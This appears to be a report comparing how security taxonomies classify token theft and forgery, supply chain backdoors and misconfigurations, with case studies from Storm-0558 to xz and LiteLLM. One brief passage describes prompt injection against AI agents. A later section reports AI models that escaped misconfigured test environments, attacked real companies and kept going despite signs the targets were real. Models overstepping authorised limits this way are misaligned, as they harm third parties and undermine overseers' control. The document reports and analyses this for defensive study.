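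About ten days after the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft realised that its identity system had not issued the tokens. Almost immediately after disabling the key, Microsoft saw Storm-0558 try to regain access to the same mailboxes by phishing. The group could no longer bypass the login check and now needed ordinary credentials.

How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft said in September 2023 that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It corrected that account in March 2024 because it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis still involves an engineer's account that the group compromised in 2021 by capturing a login token and replaying it. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. If they are connected,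 the stolen token helped the group get the key, which let it forge as many new tokens as it wanted.

#### Which defences would have worked?

The Board recommends several changes to how cloud companies handle tokens. The table compares three of them with two more familiar measures.

| Measure | Stops a stolen password? | Stops a stolen session token? | Stops a forged token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the user's password | Yes | Only if the service also ends open sessions | No |
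| Multi-factor login | Usually | No | No |
| Tying each token to one session or request | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Checking each token against a record of those issued | No | No | Yes |
| Replacing the signing key | No | Yes, if that key signed it | Yes |

Tying tokens to a session doesn't reliably stop forgery, because an attacker with the signing key may be able to tie a forged token to their own session. Checking tokens against a record of those the identity system issued catches forged tokens but not stolen ones, which are on the record. Google uses such records as much as possible. The Board accepts that they can't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's tokens.

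Replacing keys automatically, for example every month, would limit how long a thief could use a stolen key, though it would not prevent theft. The key from 2016 still worked seven years later.

Forged tokens also fit awkwardly into the catalogues. ATT&CK gives them a separate technique, and MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* explains that the attacker creates a new credential instead of taking one from a user. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1606 Forge Web Credentials* links that technique to two VERIS entries, "unknown" and "session prediction", a type of exploited vulnerability, but Storm-0558 didn't predict anything. An analyst could reasonably record the attack as an exploited vulnerability instead, but that code alone would leave out the stolen key. The analyst might also have no CVE number to add, because cloud companies don't always register flaws that customers don't have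 to fix.

### Tokens that belong to programs

Many tokens pass between programs without a person handling them. If a company wants its website's chatbot to save enquiries in its customer database, an administrator approves the connection once. The database then gives the chatbot's maker an access token, often through a standard called OAuth. A longer-lasting refresh token lets the chatbot get new access tokens without asking the administrator again.

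In August 2025, attackers stole tokens of this kind from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) reports that, for part of their route, the attackers used cloud access keys left in code to move from GitHub to Amazon's cloud. TechNadu's *Salesloft Breach Exploits OAuth Tokens for Salesforce Data Theft Campaign* reports that from 8 to 18 August they used the stolen tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. Salesloft revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August.

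Token Security's *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI Chat Agent Exposes Salesforce Customer Data* puts the number of affected organisations in the hundreds. A customer could have required security keys for every employee and still lost its data, because the token identified a program and no employee had to log in. The attackers also searched the data for more credentials, so one theft could lead to others at companies with no connection to Drift. According to TechRadar's *Salesloft breached to steal OAuth tokens for Salesforce data-theft attacks*, Salesloft named passwords and Amazon access keys among the attackers' main targets.

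The database's check worked throughout. NHI Mgmt Group's *Salesloft OAuth compromise exposes NHI governance debt in SaaS* explains that the service accepts the token no matter who presents it, and that large exports can look like the program's normal work. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* suggests keeping a list of approved applications and requiring an administrator's consent for new ones. These measures reduce the number of tokens, but they wouldn't have excluded Drift, because customers had chosen to connect it.

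#### What AI agents change

The attackers don't appear to have needed Drift's AI, since the same tokens stolen from a simple scheduling program would have been just as useful. But AI agents are likely to make this kind of theft more valuable. An agent that answers email, books travel and edits files needs access to the accounts for all three, and whoever steals its tokens gets the same access.

Misuse may also be harder to notice. A conventional program that copies enquiries into a database does much the same thing every day, so a sudden export of every record should stand out to anyone watching. An agent's activity changes with each request, so a defender is less sure what is normal.

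An attacker may not have to steal the token, and could instead use prompt injection to get the agent to fetch a file and send it out. The agent would be using its own valid token and the check would identify it correctly, so neither of RAND's two categories describes the attack. The useful defence here is authorisation. An agent that only books travel should not be able to open the payroll files, whoever is giving it instructions.

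AI applications are exposed to ordinary cookie theft too. *Steal Web Session Cookie*, in MITRE's ATLAS, describes attackers who get a malicious script into the text an AI system displays. If the application shows that text unsafely, the script runs in the user's browser and can steal the session cookie.

### The help-desk reset and the stolen session token

The caller in the invented incident got a working password, so the login check worked correctly. But "stolen" is an odd word for that password, because the help desk created it for the caller and the employee had never used it. The failure happened on the telephone, where staff either didn't check the caller's identity or didn't check it well enough.

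A stolen session token is hard to classify for a different reason. It is a credential because it proves who a user is, but it exists only because a login has already succeeded. The comparison below shows how the catalogues treat the two cases. VERIS doesn't prescribe defences, so its entries give the ones a reader would probably infer.

| Scheme | Help-desk reset | Defence it suggests | Stolen session token | Defence it suggests |
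|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Social engineering, or an alternative way to log in | Security keys, or a stricter reset procedure | Compromising existing credentials | Protect the token and cancel it after a theft |
| ATT&CK | Social Engineering, then Valid Accounts | Extra verification before a reset | Steal Web Session Cookie, then Use Alternate Authentication Material | Shorter cookie lives and registered devices |
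| VERIS | Pretexting, then use of stolen credentials | Staff training and multi-factor login | Use of stolen credentials | Multi-factor login |

RAND's first placement of the help-desk reset could mislead a company. RAND recommends security keys against phishing, but they don't help if the same help desk will register a new key for anyone with a convincing story. Classifying the call as an alternative way to log in better identifies the problem, which is that getting the password reset was easier than learning it. Although ATT&CK places the technique under Stealth, MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends more verification for help-desk resets.

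A company should probably treat its help desk as part of the login check. Staff could call the employee back on a number already on file and refuse to reset the password and the second login step in the same call. Training alone leaves the decision to one person under pressure from a persuasive stranger.

ATT&CK classifies stolen session tokens most usefully because it separates them from stolen passwords, so an analyst who finds the right technique also finds defences that work against it. However, its entry describes the attacker as getting in "without needing credentials", which makes sense only if "credentials" means passwords and the like. RAND explicitly counts cookies as credentials.

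VERIS probably puts stolen passwords and stolen session tokens under the same code. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1550.001 Application Access Token Mappings* links the use of stolen application tokens to "use of stolen creds", and a session cookie would presumably go there too. A manager who sees that code on 50 incidents might buy multi-factor login for the whole company. That would be money well spent if 40 of them involved stolen passwords, but if 40 involved stolen tokens, most of the attacks would have succeeded anyway. The incident record should therefore name the kind of credential. Responders also need to know it during an attack, because resetting the password without ending the session may not remove the attacker.

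## How does a backdoored component or supplier open the way in?

When a component contains a backdoor, the target's own staff install the attacker's way in because they trust the supplier, whereas most attackers have to get past the target's defences. A company that installs every update on the day of its release closes known flaws quickly, but if an attacker has tampered with an update, that company is among the first to run the attacker's code.

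Supply chain compromise often involves a backdoor but doesn't have to. An attacker who steals a supplier's login and uses it against a customer has planted nothing, and a dishonest programmer can plant a backdoor in their own employer's systems without involving a supplier. There are four main routes:

| Route | What the victim trusts | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's update | The vendor's signature | SolarWinds, 2020 |
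| An open-source package | The volunteers who maintain it | xz, 2024 |
| A deliberately weakened algorithm or product | The standard or the maker | Dual_EC, standardised in 2006 |
| A supplier who already has access | The supplier's account or connection | Salesloft Drift, 2025 |

### SolarWinds: a vendor's update

Large organisations use Orion, a program made by SolarWinds, to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program. Their software waited for an Orion build to begin, swapped in an altered source file, and then put the original back, so programmers who looked at the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result like any other update, and customers' computers accepted it because the signature was genuine.

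Up to 18,000 customers installed a tampered version from March 2020 onwards. The intruders went further into only a small fraction of those customers' networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. A count of victims could therefore be about 18,000 if it includes everyone who had the backdoor, or about 100 if it includes only those whose networks the intruders went further into. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December, while investigating a break-in on its own network.

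RAND notes that the operation affected Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which supply many AI companies. RAND lists SolarWinds a second time, under attacks on the login check, because the intruders forged Microsoft cloud tokens once they were inside. Both entries are justified because the update and the forgery were separate steps.

### xz: an open-source package

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. One volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts, probably under the same control, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and began publishing releases.

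In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of xz with a backdoor. Most of the backdoor was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script in the release package, but not in the project's public code, built the hidden part into the finished program. On some Linux systems, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely, indirectly loads part of xz. The backdoor interfered with a step in the server's login check and ran commands for anyone who held one particular secret key, while the server worked normally for everyone else.

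Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor five weeks later because SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might well have reached millions of machines. When Freund found it, the backdoored version had reached test editions of several Linux systems but few ordinary servers, and there is no known case of anyone using the backdoor.

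### Dual_EC: a weakened algorithm

Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST standardised a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number is easy, but working out which number someone used is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible.

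The generator holds a secret number s. At each step it calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate, then calculates sP to get its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points made sure that P = dQ, and kept d. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict everything it will produce afterwards. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, so they have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. The output looks random to anyone who doesn't have d.

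Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007 but did not claim that anyone had kept d. In 2013, news reports based on leaked documents alleged that the US National Security Agency had put the backdoor there. NIST advised against using the generator that year and later withdrew it. Someone else can also take over a backdoor of this kind. In 2015, Juniper Networks, whose firewalls used Dual_EC, disclosed that someone had altered the firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q, and whoever chose the new Q could have known the matching d.

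Some backdoors work for anyone who discovers them. RAND's example is in TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces. An export version limited keys to 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Any attacker can use a backdoor like this once its details are published, unlike the xz backdoor, which is usable only with its key.

RAND expects that only a few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies could plant a backdoor in widely used infrastructure, because doing so takes influence over standards or technology. Dual_EC fits that description, but xz fits it less well. Many analysts suspect that a state was behind Jia Tan, but the method mainly took patience and programming skill, and Jia Tan gained the necessary influence by volunteering.

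### A supplier who already has access

Attackers broke into the company that looked after the heating and ventilation at Target, an American retailer, and used its access to get into Target's network. They did not need to tamper with anything Target had bought. According to RAND, the breach exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

In the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025, described in the previous section, the attackers used tokens from one supplier to copy data held by another. They did not need access to the victims' networks, so the victims' own logs may have contained little sign of the theft.

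### Packages that spread by themselves

npm is the main public collection of packages for JavaScript, the language behind most websites. One package often depends on dozens of others, which the installer fetches automatically, so developers run a lot of code by people they have never heard of.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found one that could publish to npm, it added itself to the developer's own packages and published new versions, which infected more developers. The attacker had to compromise only the first few accounts. Another wave in November infected hundreds more packages.

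In May 2026, a related worm infected 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, and then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported another worm in August. The two billion monthly installs measure the packages' popularity, not the number of infections, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly and many installs would have fetched a clean version.

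### LiteLLM: a package for AI developers

Developers use LiteLLM, an open-source Python program, to connect their software to more than 100 AI models. A computer that runs LiteLLM probably holds keys to several paid AI services, so it is a good target for credential thieves. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, gives an unusually detailed account of the first attack, in March. The attackers got a publishing token for LiteLLM through a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. They then published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from computers that installed them.

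PyPI received the first warning 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the malicious versions about 1 hour and 12 minutes later. People and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times in those two and a half hours. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. So nearly half of all installs took the newest version automatically, and most of the rest were presumably set to use a specific older one.

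The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports an estimate from security researchers but notes that other groups' figures differ considerably.

LiteLLM responded by building a new release pipeline, the automated process that turns its code into a published package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments and stronger security checks. In October, according to LiteLLM, the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

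Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but didn't cancel the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and steal a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code on GitHub. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, counts three stolen GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring a second account to approve each release gives little protection when the attacker controls both accounts.

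The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Its malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. Removing the package didn't stop the attacker from using stolen credentials, so LiteLLM told users to change every password and key that the affected computer could access.

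The attack went from an exposed credential to stolen tokens, then to a malicious package and more stolen credentials. It began as a credential problem for LiteLLM but was a supply chain compromise for its users.

Attackers had targeted AI developers' packages before. RAND describes an attack on a test version of PyTorch, which many researchers use to build models. Someone replaced one of its components with a malicious package that extracted data. RAND classifies this as an AI-specific attack, although the method would have worked just as well against any other Python software. The section on AI systems covers backdoors trained into a model itself or introduced through poisoned data.

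### Where does xz belong?

The xz backdoor is a good test of a classification because it fits several classes at once. RAND's list has at least five possible places for it:

| RAND's attack vector | Why xz fits | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Code built into the organisation's own software | xz is an open-source component that other programs include | Most victims would have received it with Linux and not built it into anything |
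| Services and equipment the organisation uses | Operating systems are among RAND's examples | The attacker compromised xz, not a Linux supplier |
| Intentional backdoors in the access control system | It worked inside the server that checks logins | xz is a compression tool |
| Individual zero-days | Almost nobody knew of the flaw | One of the program's maintainers knew, having put it there |
| Placing a candidate in a job | The attacker spent years earning a trusted position | The eventual targets never hired Jia Tan |

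RAND chose the class in the top row, if xz is what it means by a malicious backdoor in "a common Linux SSH utility". It says an open-source maintainer included the backdoor unknowingly. That may be true of the Linux projects that adopted the new version, but a maintainer of xz itself planted it on purpose. The difference matters for defence because better training and account security help an honest maintainer but don't stop a dishonest one.

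Under RAND's rule for separating the classes, intentional backdoors undermine the cryptography or algorithms that control access, while supply chain attacks get into systems and networks, usually by running code. The xz backdoor fits both classes, because early warnings described it as a way past authentication, and closer analysis showed that it ran the attacker's commands before the login was complete. RAND lists Crypto AG, a cipher machine maker secretly owned by the CIA and German intelligence, under both classes.

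The labels describe different parts of the attack. "Supply chain compromise" describes how the code arrived, "backdoor" the kind of flaw it was, and "authentication bypass" what it let the attacker do. A company deciding which packages to accept needs to know how the code arrived, while one that has already installed it needs to know what an attacker could have done, since a new password would not have kept out the holder of the secret key. If a form allows only one label, "supply chain compromise" is probably the best choice, because it explains why a well-run server would have had the backdoor.

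### What Verizon's third-party figure counts

Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 study, compared with 30% a year earlier, an increase of 60%. It would be easy to read this as meaning that nearly half of all breaches come from attacks like those on SolarWinds or LiteLLM. The figure actually combines three kinds of relationship:

- A vendor's product let the attacker in, because of either a planted backdoor or an ordinary vulnerability.
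- A vendor was storing the organisation's data, and the attacker took it from there.
- A vendor had a connection or credentials to the organisation's systems, and the attacker used them.

Ordinary vulnerabilities add many breaches to the third-party total. If a company ignores a patch for two years and an attacker exploits the flaw, the breach counts as third-party involvement because another company wrote the software. Verizon says that most of its cases of exploited vulnerabilities count this way. The share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose by 11 percentage points in the same year that the share with third-party involvement rose by 18, so ordinary flaws may account for much of the increase in third-party involvement. The comparison is rough because the two percentages cover slightly different sets of breaches.

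RAND's supply chain category is similarly loose. RAND defines these attacks as intentionally undermining a supply chain, but its examples include Log4Shell, an accidental flaw in a widely used Java component.

Small details can also decide whether a breach counts as involving a third party. In the invented help-desk incident, the caller deceived the company's own staff, so no third party was involved in the initial access. If the company had hired another firm to run its help desk, the same call would count, because Verizon includes vendors who are tricked into handing over credentials. Verizon would still record the attacker as external, because VERIS uses the "partner" label only when the partner itself starts the incident, which is rare.

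The 48% is a reasonable measure of how much organisations depend on the security of others, but not of how often attackers plant backdoors. Verizon found that many of the widely reported cloud incidents of 2025 resulted from weak authentication or accounts with more access than they needed.

### What signatures and inventories can detect

A digital signature on a program shows that someone with the maker's key approved it and that nobody has changed it since. A signed build record, often called provenance, also shows which code the program came from and which system built it. These measures work well against impostors, because an attacker who uploads a fake package under a familiar name can't produce a record showing that it came from the real project.

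They work less well when the attacker is inside the real project's build process, as happened at TanStack. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, reconstructs that attack:

1. An automated job that handled outsiders' proposed changes was wrongly configured and ran their code with the project's own rights.
2. The attacker's code left a poisoned file in storage that other jobs shared.
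3. The genuine release job later picked up the file, which stole the job's identity token and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

The resulting records accurately named the project and the release process, so a customer who checked both would have accepted the packages.

The security company StepSecurity and the SLSA project disagree about what failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports StepSecurity's view that the packages carried valid records at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project replies that the signatures were valid but the build system did not meet that level, which requires that one build cannot poison another's storage or reach the signing key. That is correct by SLSA's definitions, but a customer looking at the package had no easy way to tell that the build system fell short. The project also accepts that its standard does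 not cover the unsafe job settings that started this attack.

As another defence, an independent party can rebuild the program from the same source code and compare the two builds. The table shows how well signatures and rebuilding would have worked in each case.

| Case | What a genuine signature or record showed | Would a rebuild have differed? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | SolarWinds issued the update | Yes, but outsiders did not have the source code |
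| xz | A maintainer issued the release | Yes, if built from the public code, which lacked the script |
| Dual_EC | The maker issued the product | No |
| TanStack | The project's own release process built the package | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | LiteLLM's pipeline built the package | Not if the attacker had changed the source code |

Rebuilding would have caught the xz backdoor only because Jia Tan kept the script out of the public code. If everyone rebuilt packages this way, a malicious maintainer would have to put the whole backdoor in the public code. That would be riskier but far from impossible, since few people read the code of a compression tool. A signature doesn't protect users from a malicious maintainer either, because it is supposed to prove that the maintainer approved the release. SLSA has a separate set of standards for recording whether someone else reviewed each change, which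 would help a project with several active maintainers. But xz had only one overworked volunteer besides Jia Tan, and an attacker using a fake identity to contribute code could create another to review it.

Products using Dual_EC would have passed every check, because their makers had followed the published standard correctly. Only cryptographers who questioned the standard could find the problem.

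A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a program and their versions. Once Freund announced his discovery, a company with a complete inventory could have found its affected machines in minutes. Before then, the inventory would have listed the backdoored version of xz without any warning, because it records what is installed and not whether it is safe. Inventories can also miss short attacks. If a computer installed the malicious version of LiteLLM and updated the next day, the inventory would show a clean version, although the attacker already had the computer's credentials. To find such machines, the company also needs a history of what it installed.

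PyPI recommends the simpler measure of waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM in both attacks, because they were on PyPI for only about two and a half hours in March and two hours in October. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks, or the SolarWinds attack, which lasted nine months. Waiting also delays patches, and attackers can now exploit some flaws within hours of a patch's release. PyPI therefore suggests pairing the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and some update tools skip the wait for security fixes.

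## When is a misconfiguration an attack pathway?

A company can install every patch, protect every login and vet every supplier, and still leave a folder of confidential files open to the public. An attacker who finds the folder can read the files without an exploit or a stolen password. RAND calls this "bypassing primary security system altogether", because the attacker reaches the data by a path the security team was not thinking about.

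A misconfiguration is part of an attack pathway when an attacker can reach it and it brings them closer to their goal. A public folder of canteen menus may be misconfigured, but it isn't part of a pathway if the menus don't help the attacker. RAND's experts used a similar test when they scored attack vectors, counting an attack as successful only if it directly helped someone steal model weights.

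A misconfiguration can be the whole attack pathway or just one step in it. According to RAND, attackers in 2017 held nearly 23,000 databases to ransom after finding them open without a password. In the invented help-desk incident, the open storage was only the last step, because the caller first needed an employee's login to reach it.

### Wrong settings, extra copies and other ways to log in

One of the three attack vectors in RAND's category covers wrong settings and security policies that nobody carried out. In 2019, a misconfigured firewall at the American bank Capital One gave an intruder access to the bank account information of 80,000 customers. In 2023, it emerged that Microsoft had exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token whose permissions covered far more cloud storage than the company intended. The storage service applied those permissions correctly. The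 exposed data included passwords, backups of employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. A wrong setting also led to the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, described below.

Extra copies of data are another vector, because an organization may guard the main copy well and neglect the others. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment that did not serve customers, and attackers exploited it. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

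AI companies make extra copies of model weights in the normal course of work, and many of these copies involve no misconfiguration. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at earlier stages, and researchers copy weights for experiments and forget to delete the copies. The security team can protect a copy better if it knows about it, so it first has to search for any unknown copies.

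The remaining vector is an alternative way to log in, such as a procedure for forgotten passwords or urgent access. Attackers got into the software company Citrix by trying likely passwords through IMAP, an older method that mail programs use to fetch messages. Older login routes like this may not require a second step, so a company can require multi-factor login on its main page and still be exposed. RAND thinks finding such a route takes a systematic search, but using it should be fairly easy.

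### A flaw, an error, a method or a risk?

The main classifications differ on what a misconfiguration is. Howard and Longstaff treat configuration as one of three kinds of vulnerability, alongside design and implementation. Their examples are default passwords, new files that every user can change, and vulnerable services left switched on. VERIS classifies misconfiguration as an error, along with misdirected emails and lost documents. RAND treats it as an attack vector.

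OWASP (2025), a non-profit project on software security, treats "Security Misconfiguration" as a risk in its own right and ranks it second among the ten most critical risks to web applications, up from fifth in 2021. OWASP had test data on more than 2.8 million applications, and 3.00% of those tested had at least one of the 16 weaknesses in this class. It was not surprised by the increase, because more and more of an application's behaviour depends on settings. The ranking also takes into account how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage they can do, so cryptographic failures came fourth even though they were more common, at 3.80%.

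CWE, MITRE's list of weaknesses, includes OWASP's misconfiguration class only as a grouping. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A02:2025* prohibits analysts from labeling a real vulnerability with that class, so they have to choose a more specific weakness. This is sensible, because an administrator can't tell from the word "misconfiguration" alone which setting to change.

Much of this disagreement is harmless. An open folder is a flaw in a system, the result of somebody's mistake and a way in for an attacker, and each scheme records the part it needs. But the schemes can also disagree about whether a case belongs in the class at all. VERIS does not count unwise but deliberate choices as errors, and Open Risk Manual's *Technical Error*, which cites VERIS, also excludes those made "by default". These exclusions affect some very common cases:

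| Case | Howard and Longstaff | VERIS | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a folder to the public by mistake | Configuration vulnerability | Error | Wrong configuration |
| Nobody changes a device's default password | Configuration vulnerability | Unclear | Password guessing, or wrong configuration |
| A company deliberately keeps an old, weak mail login | Configuration vulnerability | Not an error | Alternative way to log in |

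VERIS does not clearly classify an unchanged default password. It resembles an error because the administrator left something undone, but the VERIS definition of error excludes things left undone by default. Such cases are fairly common. Verizon found between 45,000 and 50,000 outdated wireless modems whose management pages were open to the internet. It warns that such devices often have either unpatched flaws or "configuration oversights" such as default passwords, and that attackers use them to relay attacks on other organisations.

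For a team protecting a system, RAND's approach is the most useful of these, because a weak login is equally dangerous whether it was left by accident or on purpose. VERIS is more helpful for preventing future mistakes, since it also records who made past ones. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, uses Verizon's figures this way. It cites Verizon's 2023 finding that misconfiguration accounted for 21% of error-related breaches, and notes that developers and system administrators make most of the errors because they configure the systems.

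### What Verizon's ranking leaves out

Verizon classifies misconfigurations as errors, and its ranking of initial access vectors covers only breaches that involved neither error nor misuse. Exploited vulnerabilities lead that ranking with 31%. If a company put a customer database online without access controls and a stranger read it, Verizon would count a breach but exclude it from the ranking. The absence of misconfiguration from the ranking is therefore no evidence that it is rare.

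Including these breaches would probably not change the top of the ranking. Verizon recorded 1,750 breaches in its miscellaneous errors category. If all of them were added to the roughly 20,000 breaches in the ranking, errors would account for about 8%, ahead of pretexting at 6% but well behind credential abuse at 13%. Misconfiguration would account for only part of that 8%, because the category also includes other common errors, such as sending data to the wrong person.

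The recorded number is probably too low, however. Verizon reports that security researchers find most of the exposed databases, and that it does not know how often other people have copied the data first. Of the 1,757 error incidents in its records, only seven lack a confirmed disclosure. Organisations probably rarely report mistakes that seem to have done no harm, since it seems unlikely that almost every mistake exposes data to somebody.

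Other misconfigurations may be in the ranking under a different name. If an administrator's account lacks multi-factor authentication and an attacker logs in with a stolen password, an analyst would probably record credential abuse and might not mention the missing authentication step.

### How long bad settings last

Verizon obtained data from inside the cloud accounts of companies that supply other organisations. It measured how quickly these suppliers corrected two groups of problems:

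| | Missing or weak multi-factor login | Weak passwords and excessive permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix half of the findings | About a month | Almost eight months |
| Suppliers that fixed all of them | 23% | 31% |
| Findings that remained open in the long run | About 32% | Close to 50% |
| Sample size | 7,513 | 354 |

Suppliers fixed the login problems much faster, but fewer suppliers fixed all of them. This may be because a typical supplier had more login problems to find and fix, and so more chances to miss one. The eight-month figure comes from a far smaller sample and is less certain.

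Even so, eight months is much longer than the median of 43 days for fully patching a flaw on the KEV list. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but there is good reason to expect a gap. A software maker that discovers a flaw usually announces it and supplies a patch to every customer, whereas a company has to find its own bad settings and work out how to correct them.

Excessive permissions are much harder to recognise than a missing second login step, because someone has to decide how much access each account needs. Verizon calls this "an almost impossible task" under normal time pressure, given how detailed cloud settings are.

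Publicity about attacks may also help. In another dataset, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multi-factor login on a cloud infrastructure service. Only 14% had one on Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a series of widely reported thefts. Verizon believes most Snowflake customers had learned from those attacks.

### The Claude models that reached the internet

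Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The earliest incident was in January, and nobody noticed the open connection until July.

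Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three to come to light:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
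- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application.

The fourth incident, the one in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In the first three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. One poor security setting let the models out of the test environment, and others helped them into the victims' systems. A victim's VERIS record would probably show hacking by an outsider and omit the setting in the test environment, because that error happened at another organisation.

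Nine days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The results were similar, but the two incidents call for different defences. OpenAI's environment had a flaw that its maker did not know about, while Anthropic or its partner could have found the open connection by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet.

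#### Anthropic's assessment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), reasoning that the models had been misled about their surroundings. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned. It found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

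Much of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. It behaved much the same when researchers gave it clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped on its own after realising its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

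The misconfiguration explains only how the models could reach real systems, not what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures. This is a fair account of the exposure, because the same outside partner built all four tests and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it doesn't adequately explain the models' conduct, since Anthropic also says that Claude should behave appropriately even when other protections fail.

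Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth, and it agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

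## What changes when the target is an AI system?

The attacker in the invented help-desk incident stole a model's weights without querying the model. The phone call, the server exploit and the open storage could have been used just as well to steal a payroll file. Other attacks work only because the target is a model. The attacker tampers with its training data, gives it misleading inputs, or collects its outputs to find out how it works.

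Catalogues of attacks on AI often cover only this other kind. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy for the field, leaves attacks on the computers that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* includes model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model from its answers, but excludes the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device. An attacker can obtain a company's model either way, but patching the device would stop only the theft. A company that relied on one of these catalogues alone would find nothing about most of the steps the help-desk attacker took.

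### What each attack needs and gains

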